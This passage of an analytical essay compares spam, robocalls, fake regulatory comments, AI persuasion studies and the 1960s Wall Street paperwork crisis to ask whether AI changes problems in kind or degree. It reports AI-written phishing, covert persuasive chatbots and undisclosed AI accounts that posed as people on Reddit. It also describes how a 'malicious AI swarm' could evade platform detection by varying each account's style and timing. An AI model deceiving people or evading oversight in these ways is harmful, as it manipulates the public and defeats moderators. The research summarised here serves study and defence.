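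At today's maximum fine, those pharmacy messages would carry a liability of more than $18 trillion, so a heavier penalty would have made no difference. Volume was only part of the problem, because one successful case against Storm's owners could have covered every message. But investigators had no easy way to find them, because the messages came from tens of thousands of other people's computers, infected without their knowledge.

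Rao and Reiley estimated that spam costs almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times spammers' revenue. They considered the $20 billion conservative, and other writers often cited $50 billion. The true ratio may be higher than a hundred, since the costs cover only the United States and the revenue is worldwide. Rao and Reiley added that the costs would have been much greater if companies had not spent so much on technology to stop spam. Mail providers were among the victims, and they had a stronger motive to act than any prosecutor did.

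### Filters and sender authentication

The first effective defence was to sort messages by their content. In a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn from examples. If a word appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of wanted messages, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 20, so even odds become 20 to 1. A second such word raises them to 400 to 1 if the two words occur independently. Words typical of wanted messages lower the odds. The filter updates its percentages each time a user marks a message as junk.

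A filter like this detects and judges each message in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm's machines send messages to test accounts, and Gmail let through about one pharmacy message in 15,000. Providers also shared lists of computers that had sent spam. Among machines that were added to one such list after Storm gave them work, the median delay before listing was an hour and a half.

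Spammers adapted to filters by varying the wording of each message and sending more. If a filter stops half of a sender's messages and sending is nearly free, the sender can send twice as many. Filters therefore did more to protect readers than to reduce traffic on the network.

Authentication made filters more reliable, because it let them judge the sender as well as the words. The Federal Trade Commission held a summit on it in late 2004, and engineers eventually produced three standards that work together:

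- SPF, published in 2006, lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM, from 2007, adds a digital signature that shows which domain vouches for a message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- DMARC, from 2012, checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed either test, and lets its owner ask for messages that fail to go to the junk folder or be refused.

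Authentication stops a fraudster from using a bank's real domain, and it gives each domain a reputation it can lose. But none of the three methods shows that a sender is honest, because a fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate it.

For years, many legitimate senders did not authenticate their email. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, which Google defines as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscription for marketing mail, honour unsubscribe requests within two days and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 percent. Microsoft adopted similar authentication rules for its consumer mail service in May 2025.

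Spam made up 80 to 90 percent of all email in the years before 2012, when its share seemed to begin falling, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). The security company Kaspersky put the share at about 47 percent in 2024. Most of this spam never reaches anyone's inbox.

### Three banks

Filters stop messages, but a spammer also needs to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified the shops behind them that sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and the card records showed which bank had handled each payment for the seller.

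Spammers could buy a new domain name for as little as a dollar, and thousands of companies could host a website, but few banks handled their payments. Levchenko and colleagues encountered only 13, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller who lost an account needed days or weeks to open another. The researchers suggested that American banks could refuse certain card payments to the banks that spammers used, and could update the list of those banks faster than sellers could switch to new ones.

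Something close to this soon happened. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations over two years as the pressure grew. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Banks hold back part of a risky customer's revenue for months, so the seller often lost that money too, in many cases more than $1 million.

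After a complaint closed an account, 69 percent of sellers moved to a new bank, compared with 45 percent after accounts closed for other reasons. The share whose sales stopped was similar, at 21 and 18 percent. The exception was pirated software, where one company reported every new account so persistently that, according to a post on a Russian-language forum, "all OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software).

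Pharmacy sellers held out longer. To keep out investigators, some began telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents, which also drove away real buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. By 2016, sellers of fake luxury goods had found other banks. *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (Simonite, 2016) reports that the three banks in its title handled 97 percent of 300 test purchases. Payment was still a chokepoint, but the banks were now much larger.

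### Old rules or new gatekeepers

A good part of this history supports defenders of existing rules. Fraud and the sale of counterfeit pills were illegal long before email. When Microsoft shut down Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets, in March 2011, it relied partly on trademark law, which let it seize the computers that controlled the network. Visa could act against sellers because their goods were unlawful. CAN-SPAM left mail providers free to refuse messages, and the FTC chose to let companies develop authentication rather than impose it. The substance of the law stayed largely the same while new institutions grew up around it, which is close to what Easterbrook recommended in 1996.

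Another reading focuses on who acted against spam. Mail providers detect spam, judge it and punish it by sending it to the junk folder. Card networks punish sellers by closing their accounts. Stefan Savage, who worked on the studies of Storm and the banks, told Krebs on Security that a payment complaint "doesn’t require a judge, a law-enforcement officer" or much technical skill.

Email providers' rules also differ from the law. A company can comply fully with CAN-SPAM and still have Gmail reject its messages because too many recipients complained. The act allows ten business days to honor an opt-out, while Google allows two. A small firm whose messages wrongly end up in the junk folder gets no hearing, and it may never learn why customers stopped replying.

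The second reading fits the evidence better. Existing law had established what was wrongful and gave the gatekeepers legal protection, so spam required few new prohibitions. But public enforcement alone did not control spam, and no plausible number of FTC lawyers could have inspected billions of messages a day. By the test for a qualitative break, the old regime failed and was replaced by a largely private one.

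Spam did not show signs of decline until 2012, eighteen years after Canter and Siegel's advertisement. The largest mail providers began to insist on authentication only in 2024, twenty years after the FTC had called for it.

### Robocalls

Unwanted telephone calls are a useful comparison because the law was stricter and the gatekeepers acted later. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most marketing calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller deliberately broke the law. Internet calling later made calls almost free and let callers display any number they liked.

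Fines had little effect on callers whom officials could not find or who had no money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had fined robocallers $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790.

Congress responded that year with a law requiring caller authentication. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing whether it knows the customer and whether the customer has the right to use the number. Large companies had to adopt the system by June 2021. But the signature is lost if the call passes through older equipment, and a careless company can vouch for almost anyone who pays.

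In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, on February 8, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the 1991 act. The ruling is a strong example for the degree-only argument, because the act covered a new tool without any change to its text.

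Another part of the same act has become outdated. It restricts "automatic telephone dialing systems", which it defines as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment without such a generator falls outside the definition, and many modern systems dial from a stored list instead. The AI ruling may also be less secure than it looked, because in June 2025 the Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the act.

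Settling that the law applied did not noticeably reduce the number of calls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include welcome calls, such as appointment reminders. The consumer group PIRG, using YouMail's data, counted about 2.6 billion scam and telemarketing calls a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.1 billion in 2024. Complaints to the FTC, however, fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Better blocking may explain some of that fall, but people may also have given up complaining.

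One measure did work quickly. In July 2022 the FCC ordered telephone companies to stop carrying calls from a group that sold car warranties and had made more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. By the agency's count, car warranty calls fell by 99 percent. In this case the telephone companies acted on a public order, under rules that a court could review.

### AI-written spam and fraud

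AI cannot make an ordinary spam message much cheaper, because Storm's owners were already paying almost nothing for each one in 2008. The labor behind a persuasive fraud still cost money, since someone might have to research the victim, write fluently in the victim's language and keep up a conversation for weeks. That expense limited targeted fraud much as postage had once limited junk mail.

Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated in June 2025 that AI had written 51 percent of the spam in their sample that April. They had trained a program to recognise AI-written text, treating messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. The share was only 14 percent for emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, which depend more on knowing the target. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer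 mistakes than the human-written ones, but were no more urgent in tone. The figures do not show whether the total amount of spam increased.

Experiments give a better idea of what happens when the effort disappears. In a study released in late 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent messages to 101 volunteers. Of those who received fully automated, personalised messages, 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as for messages that human experts wrote, compared with 12 percent for a generic message. In a 2025 test by Heiding and Reuters, about 11 percent of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails that chatbots had written. A click is still several steps away from a loss, and volunteers in a study may be less suspicious than usual.

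Automating long conversations may be a larger change. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in romance scams, where a fraudster befriends someone online before asking for money. They estimated that 87 percent of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. In a small experiment, participants chatted for a week with a person and with an AI system without knowing which was which. At the end, 46 percent complied with a harmless request from the AI, compared with 18 percent for the person.

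Fraud statistics cannot yet show how much of this has moved from experiments into crime. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 attributed about 22,000 of roughly a million complaints, and $893 million of nearly $21 billion in losses, to fraud involving AI. The AI figures are probably too low, because someone who receives a fluent email can't tell whether AI wrote it.

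## Automated propaganda and the counting of voices

Automated propaganda could do harm by persuading readers, or by making the number of voices useless as a sign of how many people hold a view. A spammer makes money only if some recipients respond, but someone who sends fake political messages may not need anyone to believe them, as long as somebody counts them.

To find out whether propaganda persuades, researchers have to compare the opinions of people who saw it with those of people who did not. But they can show that counting has failed with a single case in which one person posed as thousands and officials did not notice in time.

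### Rules that identify speakers and count audiences

Few laws limit how persuasive political speech may be. Election and broadcasting laws are mostly meant to let the public know who is speaking and who paid. An American broadcaster must announce who paid for an advertisement. If it gives or sells airtime to one candidate, it must offer equal opportunities to that candidate's rivals. Federal election law requires campaigns to report their spending and bans foreigners from spending money on American elections.

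Some of these rules include a numerical threshold. A political committee must state on any mass mailing who paid for it, and a mailing qualifies if it has more than 500 pieces of "identical or substantially similar" mail sent within 30 days. Letters still count as similar if they differ only in details such as the recipient's name or occupation. The definition assumes that anyone who writes to thousands of voters will send them much the same letter. An AI system can write a different letter to each voter, and it is unclear whether those letters would count as a mass mailing.

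The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automation. Platforms also have their own rules. Facebook, for instance, bans groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them.

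American agencies that write regulations must let the public comment on a proposed rule, and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) notes that they have to take the comments into account. Because rulemaking is not a vote, the law requires agencies to consider the content of the comments but doesn't require a tally, though officials, journalists and lobbyists count them anyway.

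### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments, a record. Four years later the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

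Fake comments supported both sides. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that large broadband companies had secretly funded. Another 9.3 million favoured net neutrality, and one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of those, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The broadband companies' group, Broadband for America, had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for advertisers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards. Nearly all of them instead took names and addresses they already had and attached them to comments those people had never seen. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that two US senators' identities appeared in the comments. The student used software that made up names and addresses.

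The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. The student's costs were probably close to zero. Neither needed AI.

The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. It said it had relied on the substance of the comments rather than their number, and a federal appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2019. So the fake comments may not have changed the outcome, but they made the total meaningless as a measure of opinion. In 2018 Ryan Singel, then a fellow at Stanford, tried to gauge opinion by setting aside form letters and duplicates. Of the roughly 800,000 comments that remained, 99.7 percent opposed repeal. This method also excluded real people who had signed a form letter, and people who write their own comments may not be typical of the public.

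Some of those responsible paid penalties under existing law. Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more later agreed to pay $615,000. Together that is about 60 cents for each fake comment in the industry's campaign, and the last settlements came six years after the comments. The broadband companies that had funded the campaign paid no penalties. James's office found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud, and Law&Crime quotes the office's conclusion that it had not found them in breach of New York law, although their conduct raised "serious concerns".

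### Comments that AI helped to write

In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier pointed out that investigators had caught the net neutrality campaign because its copied text and implausible names were easy to find. They warned that AI could produce comments that looked genuine.

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early text generator to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received on it. Volunteers he asked to distinguish some of them from human-written comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments.

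In the best-documented recent case, Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for nearly half the state's population, considered rules in June 2025 to move households from gas appliances to electric ones. More than 20,000 comments opposed the rules. Most items before the agency draw fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found from public records that the opposing comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

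In QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a spokesperson says the volume and nature of the messages raised concerns at the agency at the time about whether they were authentic. The agency's executive director received an email thanking him for his "opposition". When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that the board nevertheless rejected the rules seven to five, against its staff's recommendation.

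It is still unclear how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some residents may have agreed to let the platform write for them, which is much like signing a form letter. It is also hard to prove that the comments changed the result, because opponents including the gas company SoCalGas had campaigned against the rules in other ways. But the vote was close, and most of the board's members are elected local politicians, who have reasons to care how many residents object.

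Nine months after the vote, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Environmental groups have made a similar complaint about comments to air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026) reports their unproven claim that a campaign used residents' names without consent.

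Automation can distort a count even when every commenter is real and willing. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a citizen register an objection to housing projects and then files it against every project under review. Planners can no longer assume that someone who objects to a particular building has heard of it.

Opinion polls that recruit people online have a similar weakness. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

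### The Russian campaign of 2016

The best-known attempt to persuade voters through fake accounts relied on human labour. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed hundreds of people, many of whom posed online as Americans. By September 2016 the wider operation it belonged to had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million, according to a later US indictment. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million people might have seen the company's posts on its platform.

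American law already covered this. In February 2018 prosecutors charged the company and 13 Russians with conspiring to obstruct the agencies that enforce the rules on foreign election spending and foreign lobbying. The accused were in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Many commentators had assumed that a campaign of this size must have changed votes. Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American users during the election campaign and worked out which posts from the Russian accounts had reached their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of those users were strong Republicans who needed little persuading. In the last month before the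 election, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

The study covered only one platform, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a survey of voting choices would not measure. They see the episode as showing the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the Russian staff had produced plenty of posts, and few reached anyone who was undecided, so writing faster would not by itself have solved the problem.

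### AI against expert persuaders

AI can also hold a separate conversation with each reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that such conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours on research.

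| Persuader | Gain in agreement over a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. The AI had been writing 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

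This result bears directly on the degree-only argument, because AI's whole advantage came from doing the same thing faster and in greater volume. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

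A listener can sometimes check a claim or think of an objection while a human opponent is typing, and AI removes that pause. But the participants were also poor at spotting false claims from people, so the experiment doesn't show that the pause used to protect them or that debate depended on a human pace.

AI also did better at raising money. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

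Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold a political conversation, which most people rarely do with a stranger or a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an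 unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The three researchers conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

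Timing may explain part of the gap, because the open conversation took place after the weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade than the effects of some covert arguments. The covert chatbot could also make its case only when the topic came up, and many users may seldom have raised it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people in ordinary life hear few of a chatbot's arguments than that they resist the ones they hear.

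Even one percentage point can matter. Less than that decided Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in the 2016 presidential election, although changing an opinion on one economic policy is very different from changing a vote. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and could push the same view on all of them at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that influence may pass to the firms that decide which positions their models will argue for.

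### Swarms, demand and attention

In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues worry more about coordinated groups of AI accounts than about a single chatbot. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying their words, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms. Platforms usually catch fake accounts because many of them post the same thing at the same time. A swarm could avoid detection by giving each account its own style and schedule. It could also test many messages and spread the ones that worked.

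Schroeder and colleagues see false consensus as the central danger. People often adjust their views to what their peers seem to think. Agreement among a thousand independent people is some evidence for a claim, but a thousand accounts run by one operator are no better evidence than one. A swarm of such accounts would therefore persuade people by distorting their sense of how many others agree. The researchers present these harms as conditional and expect them to depend partly on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

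In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue against fears that AI will make misinformation much worse, because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Plenty of it is already free online, yet most people see very little, and a small group of strong partisans consumes most of it. People have limited attention, so they would leave most additional false articles unread. Those who get their news from mainstream outlets wouldn't see better-written falsehoods either. And because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance.

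The 2026 experiments support only part of this argument. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected political persuasion to keep having small effects because persuading people is difficult. That no longer holds for conversations people have agreed to have. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the covert chatbot's weak result fits the claim that attention is scarce.

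In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) now separates persuading people from getting their attention. He accepts that AI does the first well and argues that the second is the hard part. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) was designed to cover both reaching voters and convincing them. On these figures AI cuts the cost by a quarter to a half, which is useful to a campaign but tiny compared with the fall in cost that made spam possible.

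The 2023 article set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people before misleading them as "entirely speculative". The idea became less speculative when researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum in 2024 and 2025 without telling its users. Some accounts claimed invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers gave up plans to publish after the forum's moderators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) has since examined the accounts' persuasive tactics.

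The new evidence on swarms is mostly indirect. The experiments confirm that AI can write persuasively, but none tested a large group of fake people who appear to agree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, concludes that swarm capabilities "remain emerging rather than entrenched". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to real campaigns. It may not have carried over, or well-run swarms may be hard to detect, though an effect large enough to swing elections would be difficult to hide for long.

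The argument from demand and attention has little bearing on cases where voices are counted. A false article has no effect until somebody chooses to read it, but an agency has to accept every comment, and a board member may be influenced just by knowing that 20,000 arrived.

### Repairs and anonymous speech

Some fixes would tell people more about a message, and others would check who is behind it. Only the second kind would help count how many people are speaking, but unlike the first, it threatens anonymity.

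Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them just as well.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces persuasion more than labeling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a notice before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues studied, by an estimated two points or more on each, while a plain AI label again had a small effect. Such a notice places little burden on anonymous speakers, since it can reveal a message's purpose without revealing who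 sent it, but covert operators have no reason to display one.

Proof of personhood aims to prevent one person from being counted as many. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, then gives them a digital credential. When the holder visits a website, cryptography lets the site confirm that the credential is valid and that nobody has used it there before, without learning the holder's name. In a well-designed system, two websites could not work out that they were dealing with the same person.

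A credential of this kind would have stopped the lead generators that used names without consent, and the student, who would have needed 7.7 million enrolled people. But a company could still pay people to lend their credentials, and the broadband campaign was already spending 50 cents a comment. The credential also does not show who wrote a comment or whether the credential's holder has read it.

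How much identity verification restricts speech depends on its design. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected Margaret McIntyre's right to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A rule that made people post under their real names would remove that protection online, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that it could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They prefer systems that verify people but let them post anonymously. Even these exclude people who have no identity documents, and a government that controls the issuer could refuse credentials to its critics. Issuers that scan faces or eyes instead of checking documents collect data that people cannot change after a leak. People can also steal or buy verified accounts.

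The DSA leaves most of the checking to platforms, which can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of verified identity. That case took two years, and elections move faster. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The Commission opened a case against TikTok eleven days later, and Romanians voted again in May 2025. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

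Heavy duties also encourage platforms to remove too much. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real protest movements often post similar messages in bursts, so a filter that looks for coordination will catch some of them. An activist banned this way may have trouble finding out why.

An easier remedy is for agencies to stop counting comments. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended using software to group identical comments and giving people a way to have comments removed if someone else had submitted them in their names. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can also survey people it selects at random and contacts by post, so that outsiders cannot add responses. Not counting comments protects anonymous commenters, whose arguments the agency can still read. But it makes commenting less useful to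 ordinary people, who may have no legal argument to offer and only want officials to know that they object.

### Which of the two has broken

Counting comments no longer works in large open comment systems. Existing laws against impersonation and fraud covered the fake net neutrality comments, but the FCC could no longer tell from the total how many people held either view. More staff would not have fixed this. At five minutes per comment, checking 22 million would take more than 900 people a full year, and the FCC had only about 1,500 employees. The Southern California case looks more like a shortage of resources, because at the same rate one person could have checked all 20,000 comments in ten months. A better-funded agency might have done that before the vote, if enough of the supposed senders had replied.

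There is no comparable evidence that AI persuasion has left readers unable to judge arguments. AI changes people's minds in conversations they are paid to have, but most of the change fades within months, and covert AI arguments in daily use have had little effect so far. Premise 2 of the degree-only argument therefore fails for counting voices but mostly holds for persuasion, where making a false claim is the same act whether a reader hears three such claims or thirty.

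Counting voices still works where somebody checks that each one belongs to a different person. Election officials check voters against a register, and many American states check the signatures on petitions. These checks are slow and expensive. Legislators adopted them because people were stuffing ballot boxes and forging signatures long before anyone could automate either.

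## Human review and the volume of cases

Officials can check the signatures on a petition because petitions are rare. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals also rely on a person to review each item, but they cannot control how many items they receive. Wall Street had the same problem in the 1960s, long before AI was in common use.

### Wall Street's paperwork crisis

At that time, selling a share usually meant delivering a paper certificate within four business days. Clerks at brokers, banks and transfer agents (firms that kept companies' lists of shareholders) counted each certificate, checked it and recorded where it went. As many as 100 people could handle a certificate in a single transaction, according to *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* (1999), a history of the industry's share depository.

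The New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971) records that trading on the exchange grew by a third in 1967 and by another 16 percent in 1968. Brokers had been hiring salespeople and opening branches, and their clerks fell behind. The usual measure of the backlog was "fails", shares that a broker had sold but not delivered on time. The SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) puts the member firms' fails at about $850 million at the end of 1966 and $4.1 billion at the end of 1968. Fails grew almost fivefold in those two years while trading grew by about half, because a backlog can grow much faster than the workload when staff are near the limit of what they can process.

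To give the clerks time to catch up, the exchanges shortened the trading day and, from June 12, 1968, closed every Wednesday. The day after the first closure, the New York exchange traded a record 21.35 million shares, according to Time's *Wall Street*. William Jaenike, who later ran the depository, recalls in *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* that the closures only pushed trading into the remaining days.

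Brokers also hired more people to process securities. Their number rose 36 percent in 1968, according to Time's *Wall Street Blue Days for Brokers*, and some firms ran a third shift. But clerks who were already on overtime put off investigating mistakes until trading slowed. By then it was often too late to trace a certificate that had gone to the wrong place, and the firm had to buy a replacement. The SEC's *Management and Operational Deficiencies* (1971) shows member firms' losses from errors and bad debts rising from $8.8 million in 1964 to $107.7 million in 1969, almost 19 percent of their income before partners' pay and taxes. At one broker, Dempsey-Tegeler, shares that the firm owed but could not find reached $12 million, twice its net worth. Some firms made things worse by moving their records onto computers and abandoning the old books before the new system worked.

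Most of the brokerage failures came after the clerks had started to catch up. Fails fell by 55 percent during 1969, but then trading and share prices dropped, and brokers could not afford the staff and machines they had just acquired. More than 160 member firms disappeared through mergers, closures and liquidations. The exchange set aside $75 million for customers of the firms in the worst trouble. In December 1970 Congress created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which compensates customers when a failed broker cannot return their money or shares. SIPC traces its origins to the paperwork crunch and the market decline that followed.

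The lasting solution was for brokers to leave the certificates in a central vault while a computer recorded each change of owner. Accountants had recommended such a depository to the exchange in 1937, and a trial with 15 securities had worked in 1961. But state laws had to recognise transfers without physical delivery, and persuading the states took from 1962 to 1970. The exchange's vault opened in June 1968 with four securities and had serious technical problems until August 1969. In May 1973 it became the Depository Trust Company, which the exchange still owned.

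By the test for a qualitative break, the crisis was mostly strain. Almost as many shares changed hands in 1969 as in 1968, yet fails more than halved, so extra clerks and tighter procedures were clearing the backlog, though some firms could not afford them. A break would have come later, because more than ten billion American shares now change hands on an ordinary day, and no affordable number of clerks could carry the certificates. The depository prevented that break by eliminating the need to carry them, which was possible because moving 100 shares from one account to another requires no judgment.

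### Copyright takedown notices

Copyright complaints require judgment. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an owner who finds an unauthorised copy online can send the company hosting it a short notice that identifies the work and the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The company avoids liability for its user's infringement if it promptly removes the material. The user can object with a counter-notice, and the company must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

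The act does not require a person to read anything, but it is hard to see how a program could have a good-faith belief. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody, before sending a notice. It is reasonable to ask this of a lawyer writing about one web page.

Copyright owners now use programs that search for copies and send takedown notices automatically. Fifteen years ago, Google received about 250,000 notices a year, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. In 2025, owners asked it to remove more than five billion web addresses, nearly 10,000 a minute. Link-Busters, a company working for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them. If a person spent one minute on each address, Google would need more than 40,000 full-time reviewers.

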